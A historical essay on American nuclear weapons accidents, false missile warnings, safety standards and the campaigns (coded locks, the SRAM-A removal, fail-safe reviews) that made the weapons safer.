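Military leaders expressed great confidence in these devices. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", and an officer told President Eisenhower that it "approaches zero". Both statements appear in *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents. Sandia's engineers were less confident in a 1959 study from the same collection. They called safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages" and thought that nobody could make a weapon both absolutely safe and ready for war. Weaver cites another early study that put the chance of an accidental hydrogen bomb explosion at one in five per decade once crews had loaded the weapons onto aircraft. The establishment as a whole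 therefore knew more about the danger than its leaders' assurances implied.

From 1960 a Pentagon directive required a safety study of every nuclear weapon system, and any member of a study group could record a dissent. In the first fifteen years, the only civilian with a vote, from the Atomic Energy Commission, submitted more than 90 per cent of the dissents, sometimes with officers' support (Stevens 2001, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*). William Stevens, who managed nuclear safety at Sandia for many years, also reports that a colleague complained in 1967 that the laboratory had far more people checking whether weapons would work than whether they were safe.

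### Goldsboro, Thule and Damascus

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs, each with the explosive power of four million tons of TNT, fell as the aircraft broke up. One landed almost intact by parachute. The break-up had pulled out the pins that kept its generator inactive, and the bomb went through most of its normal arming sequence on the way down. One switch, still set to "safe", prevented it from exploding. The other bomb's parachute never opened, so its main battery did not start. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts inside.

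Accounts differ on how many safety devices failed on the bomb with the parachute. Weaver says three of four, while the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) gives five of six. In both accounts only one device worked, and it was not dependable. A Sandia engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969 noted that shorted wires or human error had left the same kind of switch enabled on several flights.

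Cords attached to the aircraft had pulled out the pins. Sandia had already designed kits to remove the cords, and the Air Force was due to install them. After the crash, the Air Force took this type of bomb out of service until crews had installed the kits. Stevens knew of no procedure for checking whether units installed such safety changes promptly. As with the Patriot software at Dhahran, specialists had prepared a correction before the accident, but it had not reached the weapon.

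The bomber that crashed at Thule, Greenland, was flying there as a precaution. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles, kept an armed B-52 circling near the missile-warning radar at Thule. If headquarters lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. This helped in November 1961, when SAC lost contact with both the radar and NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks. SAC ordered its alert force to prepare for take-off, but called off the alert when the crew over Thule reached the radar station. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a single telephone switch in Colorado had failed. The telephone company had assured the government that the lines had separate backup circuits, but had not provided them.

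On 21 January 1968 a bomber on this mission caught fire after a crew member stowed foam cushions against a heating vent. It crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the runway, killing one man. The conventional explosives in its four hydrogen bombs detonated and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. SAC ended its flights with armed bombers the next day. It had already cut them back after a 1966 crash contaminated farmland at Palomares, Spain. Stevens reports that the supposed reason for the earlier cut was cost, because missiles were taking over the bombers' most urgent targets. The accidents helped to end a practice that was already losing military value.

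In September 1980 an Air Force repairman dropped a heavy wrench socket in a Titan II missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas. It fell about 70 feet, bounced into the missile and caused a fuel leak. Eight and a half hours later the vapour exploded, killing one person and throwing the warhead out of the silo, where a recovery team found it intact. Sandia's specialists had already listed the B53 bomb, which shared its basic design with the Damascus warhead, among four weapons that needed urgent safety evaluation. The Pentagon had accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979, but the same four weapons still worried Sandia in the mid-1980s. The Air Force retired the last Titan II in 1987.

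### False warnings

A false warning can be more dangerous than a damaged bomb because it could lead a government to launch a nuclear attack. On 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that a missile was about to hit Florida near Tampa. They had been running a test tape of a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon and confused them. Other radars that should have checked the report were not working, and the office that normally warned operators about satellites had other duties during the crisis. NORAD learned that the report was false when nothing exploded at the expected time.

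Seventeen years later, people again mistook a simulated attack for a real one. On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. But according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software for testing the computers had somehow passed its simulated attack to the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the precise failure could not be reproduced.

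Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a report attached to Odom's White House memorandum, *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Officers had noticed within a minute that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. Brown wrote that a new rule against connecting the test computer without warning had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence. He admitted mistakes but found "considerable reassurance" in the episode because people had overridden the machine.

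Brown told Carter that officers had dismissed the warning in under six minutes and had not raised the alert level of any nuclear forces, but other records are less reassuring. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that missile crews went to their highest alert and that bombers prepared for take-off. A later National Security Archive collection indicates that NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the warning appeared. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that false alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

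Three more false alarms followed in May and June 1980. On 3 June a NORAD computer replaced zeros with 2s in its routine messages, which then reported two missiles and later 200. Bomber crews started their engines, but NORAD had apparently learned something from the November alarm and launched no fighters this time. The Pentagon blamed a failed 46-cent chip. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records an almost identical computer warning three days later. Some crews started their engines again. Brown now called the situation "very serious" and told Carter to expect another false alert some day. Repeated failures had changed his assessment within seven months, although he still trusted people to catch the errors.

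Much less is known about the Soviet Union, but the outcome of its best-documented false alarm also depended on one person's judgement. In September 1983 a satellite registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles. The satellite was working properly, and the rules required the officer on duty to report an attack. He doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, so he reported a false alarm before he could be sure.

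### The standards of 1968

In the 1960s the Pentagon typically required that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion not exceed one in a million, but did not make clear whether this meant per weapon, per year or per accident. Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for nuclear weapons, saw that this ambiguity was politically dangerous. A limit of one in a million per weapon would allow a risk of about one in a hundred across a stockpile of 10,000. Stevens writes that nobody in authority could have accepted that risk.

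In March 1968 Walske issued two clearer limits, which apply before anyone sends the signals that prepare a weapon for use:

- In normal conditions, such as storage and routine flights, the chance of a nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.
- In abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a crash, it must not exceed one in a million for each weapon exposed.

For 10,000 weapons in normal conditions, the total risk comes to one in 100,000, which Walske's advisers considered politically tolerable. They had based the standards on a risk that the country might accept rather than on measurements of how weapons behaved. Walske also told the Atomic Energy Commission that he did not expect the standards to make weapons slower or more expensive to develop. That seems to have been too optimistic, since Sandia's engineers soon found that switches and circuit boards behaved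 unpredictably in fires.

Walske also required one-point safety, meaning that if a weapon's conventional explosives go off at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT is at most one in a million. A fire or crash will usually set the explosives off at one place, whereas they have to go off in a precise pattern to squeeze the nuclear material evenly.

In about 1967, specialists estimated that a detonation at one particular point in a weapon had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a nuclear yield. Without the words "any single point", someone could have claimed that the weapon met the one-in-a-million requirement by assuming that only one accident in a thousand would set off the explosives at that point, and multiplying the two probabilities. Stevens distrusted this kind of calculation because it tends to hide how errors in the separate estimates combine.

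Engineers still multiply failure probabilities because they cannot test for such small ones directly. A weapon with two safety devices that each fail in one accident in a thousand meets the one-in-a-million standard if the failures are independent. But if one accident in 10,000 involves a fire hot enough to defeat both devices, the chance of failure is at least one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit, however well each device performs in separate tests. Modern designs reduce this problem with a part that heat reliably disables before the safety devices fail. This gives engineers a physical reason to expect safety even in accidents they have not foreseen. But Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, concedes that no number of destructive tests could cover every possible accident.

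### What zero detonations can show

Defenders of the American record can point to the absence of any accidental nuclear explosion, which is evidence about the risk per accident as well as the risk per year. Donnell counts 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons, some with extreme fires and impacts. If each accident has a probability p of causing a nuclear explosion, and the accidents are independent, the chance of N accidents without one is (1 − p)^N. For 32 accidents this gives:

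| Chance of a nuclear explosion in each accident | Chance of none in 32 accidents |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3% |
| 1 in 100 | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.997% |

The record of 32 accidents without a nuclear explosion is strong evidence against a risk of more than about 9 per cent per accident, but it does little to distinguish between smaller risks. An official who at first thought risks of one in a hundred and one in a million equally likely should, after those 32 accidents, give the lower figure a probability of only about 58 per cent.

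Even this overstates the evidence, because many of the accidents involved early bombs with removable cores and could not have produced a nuclear explosion. If only ten of the accidents could have produced one, the record would be strong evidence only against a risk above about 26 per cent per accident.

In the mid-1970s, a review of the stockpile found that nobody could predict how severe an accident would have to be to set off any of the weapons. Replacing them all would have been very expensive. According to the National Security Archive's summary of a Sandia history, senior officials decided that more studies and gradual improvement were acceptable because no accidental detonation had happened. Gradual improvement may have been sensible, but the lack of an accidental detonation was a poor reason for choosing it.

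Investigators can learn more from near misses because they can examine each safeguard separately, without waiting for an explosion. At Goldsboro, a single switch prevented an explosion after the other devices had failed. If inspections showed that crews flew with that switch wrongly enabled on one flight in a hundred, the chance of an explosion in a similar crash would be about one in a hundred, or 10,000 times what the later standard allowed.

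Near misses are hard to count. In *Historical Case Study*, the political scientist Bennett warns that the people involved have strong incentives to hide them, and that some may never have realised how close they came. Bennett thinks case studies can identify dangerous sequences of events and establish a minimum number of close calls, but probably cannot yield a precise probability. Near misses are also partly good news, since something prevented a disaster. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns to take missiles off high alert, acknowledges that only one or two safeguards failed in most known incidents.

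### Sagan's test of the two theories

Scott Sagan used this history to test normal accident theory against the more optimistic high-reliability school. American nuclear forces should have been a favourable case for the optimists, because they had money, discipline, backup systems and leaders who badly wanted to avoid an accident.

Sagan found many more close calls than he had expected, and precautions caused some of them. If the bomber at Thule had crashed into the radar station it was watching, headquarters would have lost contact with both, just as it would in a Soviet attack. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, then launched another missile from the same base in a scheduled test. Soviet observers might have mistaken the launch for the start of an attack.

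Sagan also thought the organisations learned too little. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were evidence of design problems in the warning system, but officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that they had persuaded themselves the system was "foolproof". He concluded that normal accident theory explained the record better.

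Decades without an accidental nuclear detonation do not refute normal accident theory, because the theory does not specify how soon one should happen. That is also a weakness in the theory. The organisations learned more than a simple version of Sagan's argument would predict. The Air Force withdrew the Goldsboro bombs until it had modified them, SAC stopped flying armed bombers after Thule, and NORAD kept its fighters on the ground in June 1980. But they usually corrected only the particular fault that had just been exposed. The evidence fits an establishment that could learn from accidents but often waited for one before acting on what its own specialists already knew.

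### Why war planners left out fire

*Whole World on Fire* (2004), by Lynn Eden, a researcher at Stanford University, asks why an organisation overlooked a danger that nobody had hidden. For decades, American planners estimated the damage from nuclear weapons by blast alone, although they knew that the weapons also start fires. American bombers had deliberately burned Japanese cities in 1945, and fire had destroyed much of Hiroshima. With modern nuclear weapons, fire would often do far more damage than blast.

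Eden traced the omission to routines that began before nuclear weapons existed. American air planners wanted to destroy specific factories and other important buildings with high explosives, so they hired specialists in how structures respond to pressure. After the war, the same kinds of specialists tested buildings against nuclear blast and turned the results into standard tables for planners. Planners had no comparable tables or office for fire. They left it out because they considered it too unpredictable, and so had little reason to fund research that would make it more predictable. By the early 1990s researchers had developed a way to estimate fire damage, but planners decided not to adopt it.

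A more cynical explanation is that leaving out fire made each weapon look less destructive, which could help to justify buying more. Eden gave more weight to routine, and the long history of blast research supports that view, although both explanations could be true. The case is indirect evidence about safety, because it concerns fire damage from deliberate attacks rather than accidents. It shows that an organisation can leave a well-known danger out of its plans because no office has the job of measuring it.

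In 1972 the Army asked Walske to overrule a nuclear safety committee that had found the Army's new missile-defence system inadequate. The Army's briefer presented a looser numerical limit than Walske had set in 1968, and Walske asked whether anyone could support even that. Nobody spoke until Stevens said the estimate might hold in normal conditions, but the equipment would behave unpredictably in an accident. Stevens knew, but did not mention, that the Army had used a computer program by a former Sandia reliability specialist, whose old office had studied only normal conditions. The committee's chairman then said his group did not recognise the numerical standards.

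## How nuclear weapons were made safer: who persuaded whom

American nuclear weapons became much safer between the 1950s and the 1990s, partly because a few people spent years persuading others to make changes. Three campaigns left enough records to show how they did it. The first put coded locks on weapons in Europe, the second got older bombs and missiles rebuilt or withdrawn, and the third led to two official reviews of the nuclear forces.

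### Coded locks

A coded lock, officially called a permissive action link, prevents a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters a code. Fred Iklé, an early advocate, worked at RAND, a research organisation whose main customer was the US Air Force, so he could reach military planners without being under their command. In *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, Iklé (1958) proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and adding more sensors to stop them from firing outside the conditions of authorised use.

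The armed forces saw little need for locks. Jack Howard, an engineer at the Sandia laboratory, once demonstrated a prototype to military officers. He recalled them saying that it was an interesting solution, but that they had no problem for it to solve. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. They had a point, since a lock that stops a madman can also stop a loyal officer who has lost contact with headquarters. The batteries in some early locks ran down without warning, leaving crews unable to unlock the weapons.

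Congress had a different reason to want locks. American law prohibited the transfer of nuclear weapons to other countries, but the United States was putting its warheads on missiles and aircraft that allied crews operated. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, suspected that the United States no longer had real custody of these warheads. James Ramey, who ran the committee's staff, explained in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* in 1960 that a missile in Britain needed two keys to launch, one held by an American officer and the other by a British one. He thought this gave the United States joint custody at most. The Pentagon did not officially tell the committee about the two-key system until the committee asked, and kept treating it as secret after magazines had printed photographs of an American major with his key.

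A legal memorandum of January 1960, filed with Ramey's paper, examined a plan to mount American air-defence weapons on British aircraft. The Pentagon had not yet worked out how American forces would keep custody of a weapon once it was on a British plane. The memorandum concluded that there were good arguments for calling the arrangement an illegal transfer. By November the committee's staff had outlined a study of the whole subject, including how hard it was to prevent accidental or unauthorised use while still allowing a quick response.

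Late that year, members of the committee toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Agnew later described allied aircraft standing ready with American nuclear bombs, and a lone young American sentry who was supposed to keep the bombs in American hands. By Agnew's account, he took the problem to Donald Cotter at Sandia, where engineers had been working on an electromechanical lock, and the committee soon saw the laboratory's prototype. The members could now ask the new president, John F. Kennedy, for a device that would strengthen American control while keeping the weapons in Europe, instead of only complaining about the problem.

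Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to review the options. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains Wiesner's memorandum of 29 May and the order that followed. Wiesner listed four things that a lock might achieve, in order of difficulty:

1. It could stop a single mentally ill person from using a weapon.
2. It could satisfy the legal and political requirement for American control.
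3. It could prevent American or allied troops from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in combat.
4. It could make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it by force.

He thought existing safeguards already partly achieved the first aim. The fourth needed more research, because thieves with enough time might bypass a lock unless the weapon destroyed itself. But the available equipment was good enough for a crash programme. Large bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a numerical code. On some smaller weapons, a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for an arming plug, and crews would keep the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents.

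Wiesner also answered the objection about readiness. Any level of command could hold the combinations, and in an emergency the president could release them to the American officer who guarded the weapons. The weapons would then be as ready as they were without locks, but no better protected. This made the locks easier to accept because commanders could argue later about who should hold the combinations.

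The memorandum listed five possible programmes of increasing size. The smallest covered only weapons for allied forces outside Britain. On 6 June 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160, Kennedy chose the largest, which covered every weapon in or bound for NATO commands, including those for American units. It was expected to cost about $23 million and be completed in August 1964. Kennedy also ordered urgent research into better locks.

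Kennedy's order came more than three and a half years after Iklé's memorandum, and it followed the concerns of Congress more closely than his. An American officer could use a nuclear weapon without authorisation in Nebraska as well as in Germany, but the order applied only to NATO, where Congress had a legal problem and allies wanted a larger nuclear role. The Strategic Air Command resisted locks on its bombs for almost twenty years. Alliance politics therefore best explains where the first locks went.

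Kennedy chose to put locks on weapons for American units as well as those for allied forces, although two of the smaller options would have covered only the allied weapons. Concern about allied forces therefore does not explain the full size of the programme. The wider choice probably reflected a general worry about unauthorised use, of the kind Iklé had raised. The memorandum helped to make locks respectable among specialists, while Congress pressed for them and funded them.

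All four of Wiesner's aims concerned people who might deliberately misuse a weapon. A lock of this kind did not ensure that the weapon would be safe in a fire or crash, when stray electricity might bypass the lock and reach the firing circuit.

### How the Sandia design works

Sandia's engineers developed a design to keep nuclear weapons safe in accidents in 1972, after four years of work to meet the standards Carl Walske had set for the Pentagon. The clearest public description of the design is in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), by a three-scientist panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell.

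The design puts the electrical parts that set off the warhead inside a sealed "exclusion region", whose barriers keep out stray electricity. Power for arming and firing can enter only through two switches called strong links. One closes when it receives a specific coded signal from the operator, and the other when the weapon experiences the motion of its intended flight, such as a particular trajectory or spin. A bomb that falls from a disintegrating aircraft might experience something like a real flight, so the coded signal must be one that an accident is extremely unlikely to imitate.

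Tests gave the panel confidence that each strong link would fail to isolate the warhead in fewer than one accident in a thousand. Two links that fail independently would both fail in fewer than one accident in a million, which meets Walske's limit. A hot enough fire could defeat both, so the design also includes a weak link, a part such as a capacitor that the weapon needs in order to detonate. The weak link fails permanently at a lower temperature than the strong links, so the warhead can no longer detonate by the time the fire is hot enough to let electricity in.

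Older weapons relied on ordinary components, and nobody could predict how these would behave in a fire. Stan Spray, who led a small independent safety group at Sandia, burned and crushed them to find out. He learned that charring could turn a circuit board from an insulator into a conductor. A fuse meant to melt and break a circuit could also fail, because the solder sometimes flowed back and reconnected the wires.

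### Peurifoy's sixteen years

Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. He read the known accident reports, which frightened him, and required all new designs to use the safety system. He also asked his superior, Glenn Fowler, to press for changes to the thousands of weapons already in service.

Fowler and Peurifoy first tried to persuade their own managers, and failed. At a briefing in February 1974, reactions ranged from indifference to open opposition, according to Sandia's William Stevens. Opponents argued that asking for changes would imply that Sandia's earlier work had been imperfect, and that the money would be better spent on research, since new weapons would eventually replace the old ones. Fowler and Peurifoy then briefed Major General Ernest Graves of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the weapons, but he took no action.

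Fowler next put the warning in a letter that recommended modifying or retiring many of the weapons. Peurifoy recalled that it caused an uproar in Washington because "plausible deniability had been destroyed". Cotter, who had worked on the coded lock at Sandia and was by then a senior official in Washington, was offended and replied, "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe." Officials commissioned detailed safety studies, which Stevens regarded mostly as a delaying tactic.

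In January 1975 Spray began showing officials a burned circuit board and explaining what the damage could do. By mid-1985 he and his colleagues had given about 245 briefings to 2,200 people, about 800 of them from outside Sandia. By 1990 Stevens put the total at about 5,000 people. If the same share came from outside Sandia, that would be about 1,800 outsiders.

The briefings worked well on engineers. Spray had no authority over Sandia's designers, but he taught hundreds of them a year, and he thought they listened because he was a colleague who reported directly to senior management. Peurifoy could also refuse to approve a new bomb or warhead that lacked the safety system. The first weapon with the system entered service in 1977, according to the House Armed Services Committee's panel, though Peurifoy remembered it as 1976. The Air Force supported the new devices on condition that they required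 no changes to its aircraft, no extra work for its crews and none of its money.

Weapons already in service were much harder to change. The Pentagon accepted some of Sandia's recommendations in 1979, provided the cost did not interfere with buying new weapons. Work on one widely used bomb, the Mark 28, began in 1984 and stopped a year later when the money ran out. The White House budget office had once estimated that fixing the two most common Air Force bombs would cost $360 million. In 1979 the Air Force was planning to spend at least $10 billion to equip its B-52 bombers with cruise missiles.

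Whether $360 million was too much depends on the risk. If an accidental nuclear explosion would have done $100 billion of damage, the work would have been worth its cost as long as it lowered the chance of an explosion over the bombs' remaining life by more than 0.36 percentage points. Nobody could measure a probability that small. Gordon Moe, a former White House official who later joined the campaign, could not imagine the military commands making such a comparison unless the Secretary of Defense ordered it.

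The best argument for waiting to modify old weapons was that they would soon leave service. This was reasonable in any single year, because a modification costs the same whether a weapon has twenty years left or two. But if a replacement is always a few years away, fixing the weapon that crews are handling now never seems worthwhile. Sandia's managers used the argument in 1974, and the Air Force was still using it in the late 1980s. The House Armed Services Committee's panel found that many old weapons had remained in the stockpile because officials expected new ones to replace them.

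A short-range missile called SRAM-A became the main test. Bombers on alert carried it, and its warhead lacked the new safety system. Since 1974, specialists had raised concerns that a fire during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft crashing into a loaded bomber, could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. In September 1980 a B-52 loaded with nuclear missiles caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the missiles. SRAM-A stayed on alert for almost ten more years.

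### How the missile came off alert

In 1988 Peurifoy helped recruit Moe to chair a safety review for the Department of Energy, which had taken over the civilian side of the weapons programme. Moe had begun his career at Sandia but now worked in the private sector, so no agency or general could easily punish him. His panel warned that "attention to safety has waned" and used SRAM-A as its example of bad management. He got a hostile reception when he briefed military and civilian officials.

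The breakthrough came partly by luck. In the spring of 1989 John Glenn, a senator and former astronaut, happened to visit Sandia. Peurifoy got half an hour with him and showed him a picture of the Grand Forks fire and a list of the officials who had already heard the warning. Glenn asked what James Watkins, the Secretary of Energy, thought of the warning, and learned that Watkins did not know about it. Glenn raised it with Watkins, who summoned Moe from his holiday. Moe remembers Watkins saying that an accident would be terrible, and "really embarrassing to the President".

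Watkins raised the matter with the Secretary of Defense, Dick Cheney, but the immediate result was another study. Pentagon officials also held up a routine safety report to President George H. W. Bush for more than three months because it mentioned problems with the missile's warhead. In May 1990 the armed services committees of Congress held hearings, and the *Washington Post* published a series of articles about the danger. Cheney announced on 8 June that SRAM-A would be removed from bombers on alert, and he made the decision permanent in December.

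Cheney made his announcement six months before the December 1990 report of the House Armed Services Committee's Drell panel, which people sometimes credit with this result. The panel itself wrote that the missile had come off alert "following public disclosure of the safety concern". Its report was more important for explaining the long delay and setting goals for the rest of the stockpile. At the start of 1990, only 52 per cent of American weapons were due to have the new electrical safety system, and the others did not meet the 1968 standards.

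The panel blamed much of the delay on organisation. The committees that reviewed a weapon's safety usually had a chairman from the service that would use it, and most members were officers or civilians who reported to that service. The Pentagon's senior nuclear official had to go through three layers of management to reach the Secretary of Defense. At the Department of Energy, the top weapons post had gone more than three years without a permanent holder. The panel recommended independent "red teams" to look for faults, which could take disputes unresolved at lower levels directly to both secretaries. It also said that those who wanted a weapon in service should have to prove it safe, instead of relying on a lack of evidence that it was dangerous.

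Some requests failed. The warhead of the new Trident II submarine missile used an ordinary high explosive, which is much easier to set off by accident than a newer "insensitive" kind. The insensitive explosive holds only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so using it would have required smaller yields, about 10 per cent less range, or seven warheads on each missile instead of eight. The House Armed Services Committee's panel asked the government to consider a redesign, especially since arms control might soon reduce the number of warheads on each missile anyway, but the warhead kept its original explosive.

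This history suggests that national security establishments neglect accidents more because of their incentives than because they misjudge the risks. If ignorance had been the main obstacle, hundreds of briefings should have made more difference before 1989. The Air Force accepted the same safety devices when someone else paid for them and its crews did not have to change anything. Watkins acted after he saw how an accident would hurt the president he served, which gave him a stake in safety that a bomber commander did not feel.

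Ignorance was still part of the problem. Moe had worked on nuclear weapons at the White House in the early 1970s, but nobody from Sandia had contacted him. He said he would have passed the warning up if he had heard then that engineers could not predict how the weapons would behave in an accident. Peurifoy and Fowler preferred to stay within official channels, and Peurifoy later told the journalist Eric Schlosser that he wished he had been braver. Moe also thought that the briefings, though scary, did not convey how serious the risk was after the Goldsboro crash. He noticed that officers listened more readily to Dick Brodie, a Sandia engineer and former fighter pilot, even when the two men said much the same thing.

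The end of the Cold War makes it harder to judge what persuasion achieved. By June 1990 the Soviet threat was fading, so the Air Force gave up less by removing a missile from alert than it would have in 1980. The campaign may have determined when the missile came off alert and whether anyone examined the rest of the stockpile, while changes in Europe made both steps easier to accept.

### Fail-safe reviews

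A fail-safe review examines a state's nuclear forces for ways they could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. Peurifoy's campaign focused on particular weapons, but the review also covers the warning systems, communications and procedures around them.

In the same period, Sam Nunn, the Democratic senator who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, urged the Bush administration to hold the first review, and Cheney set up an advisory committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. The committee, which reported in 1992, heard from experts outside government, had teams challenge its conclusions and took account of dissenting views, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI)'s *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). Nunn later helped to found NTI, a Washington organisation.

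One of the Kirkpatrick committee's main subjects was coded locks on submarines. The Navy had kept its missiles out of the earlier programme. As a House Armed Services Committee panel noted in 1990, this meant that a submarine crew needed an outside order to be allowed to launch, but could physically launch without any outside information. The Kirkpatrick committee considered coded devices for all nuclear weapons at sea. Official documents from 1994 and 1995 mention plans to install them on ballistic missile submarines, and NTI concludes from later accounts that the Navy finished the work in 1996 or 1997, about 38 years after Iklé's memorandum.

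The committee also studied devices that could destroy a missile after launch, in case somebody had fired it by mistake. These could be valuable because a coded lock can't stop a missile that is already in the air. But an enemy who learned the signal could use it to stop an American attack. The public record does not show what the committee finally recommended about these devices or whether the Pentagon built any.

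Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, puts the committee's total at more than 50 steps to prevent unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use. He worked on defence policy at the White House from 1993 to 2001 and was well placed to know, but most of the findings are still classified, and outsiders can confirm very few of the steps. Even where a measure appeared in later policy, the committee may not have been the cause. NTI found at least four of its ideas in a Pentagon paper from November 1991, when the committee was still at work. Either group of officials could have taken the ideas from the other, or both could have thought of them separately.

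No similar review followed for three decades. According to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*, NTI began campaigning for a new one in early 2020. Nunn led the campaign with Ernest Moniz, a physicist and former Secretary of Energy, and they argued that cyberattacks had created dangers the 1992 committee could not have examined. They were outsiders by then, but they had unusually good access. Nunn had once chaired the committee that now helped to write the defence bill.

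Congress put the requirement into the defence authorisation act for 2022, which became law in December 2021, less than two years after the campaign began. The act required the Secretary of Defense to commission an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of the country's nuclear weapons and their supporting systems, modelled on the 1992 review. The Biden administration repeated the commitment in its October 2022 nuclear policy document. The reviewers finished in 2024 and briefed Congress, according to NTI.

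The campaign has won a review, but it has not yet shown publicly that the review made an accident less likely. NTI's account of the results ends with the briefing and does not identify any safeguard that the Pentagon adopted because of the review. Secrecy could explain this, since evidence of the submarine locks took years to become public. Andreasen had warned in September 2024 that the next president would have to ensure that the recommendations took effect, and he wanted such reviews to become routine. By September 2026 NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* was calling for a new generation of reviews in every nuclear-armed country, because armed forces were adding AI to nuclear systems without adequate safeguards.

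NTI has also tried to interest other governments in fail-safe reviews. One attraction is that a country can hold a review alone, without a treaty or foreign inspectors. Since 2023, NTI and its partners have held workshops with officials and experts from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan. A joint statement in favour of such reviews had five leading sponsors, including the former Russian foreign minister Igor Ivanov. NTI describes this work as building support and knowledge, which is an earlier stage than a government agreeing to examine its own forces.

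### What the campaigns have in common

Nunn was a powerful senator during the first fail-safe review and a private citizen during the second, so it helps to treat the two separately.

| | Coded locks in Europe | Fixing older weapons | Review of 1990–92 | Review of 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider or outsider | A RAND analyst, then Congress and laboratory engineers | Sandia engineers, later helped by a former insider | A senator | Former senior officials outside government |
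| Ready technical fix | Yes, a prototype lock | Yes, from 1972 | Yes for submarine locks | No single fix |
| Sponsor with budget power | Congress and the president | None until 1989 | Congress and the Secretary of Defense | Congress |
| Triggering event | The committee's tour of European bases | Hearings and press reports in May 1990 | The weapons scare of 1990 and the end of the Cold War | None that stands out |
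| Delay | 3.6 years from memorandum to order | 16 years from first warning to removal of SRAM-A | About 6 years until submarines had locks | Under 2 years to the mandate, about 4 to the finished review |

The delays are only roughly comparable, because a president's order is easier to obtain than a modified weapon, and a review is easier than either. They also depend on the starting date chosen, and the six years for submarine locks would be 38 if measured from Iklé's memorandum.

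Support from somebody who controlled money or could give orders seems to have mattered most. For fifteen years Peurifoy had a working design and strong evidence and kept pressing his case, but the older weapons remained in service until Watkins, Congress and the press became involved. Being an insider gave Peurifoy access to secret accident reports and the power to block unsafe new designs, both of which he would have lost by resigning, but it also made him reluctant to go over his superiors' heads.

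A ready technical fix helped, perhaps mainly by giving newly worried politicians something specific to demand, but it did not bring quick action by itself. Officials usually changed course when powerful people saw the problem for themselves or read about it in a newspaper, rather than in response to an accident. The Goldsboro crash and the fire at Grand Forks did, however, give campaigners good examples.

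What officials have to give up also affects whether they can be persuaded, as the campaign against biological weapons suggests. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, learned about the American biological weapons programme in the early 1960s and decided that only the president could end it. He wrote papers for Henry Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague who had become Richard Nixon's national security adviser, and Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. Meselson was a skilful advocate with excellent connections, but he also thought the armed forces had never liked these weapons. Peurifoy, by contrast, was asking for money and for changes to bombs that the Air Force valued.

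These conclusions are tentative because the table covers only four campaigns. Even if each of its first four rows had only two possible answers, there would be sixteen combinations. Several people and institutions also appear in more than one column. Nunn helped bring about both reviews, and concern about weapons safety in 1990 contributed to two of the outcomes.

A more serious problem is that failed campaigns leave fewer records. Historians seldom write about an engineer who gives up after one bad meeting, and the engineer's memorandum may stay classified. Suppose that 100 people tried to get a weapon changed and ten succeeded. If historians wrote about nine of the successes and nine of the 90 failures, half of the published cases would be successes, although the true rate was one in ten. This bias can especially distort lessons about character. Peurifoy was extraordinarily persistent,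 but many people who failed and are unknown outside their laboratories may have been too.

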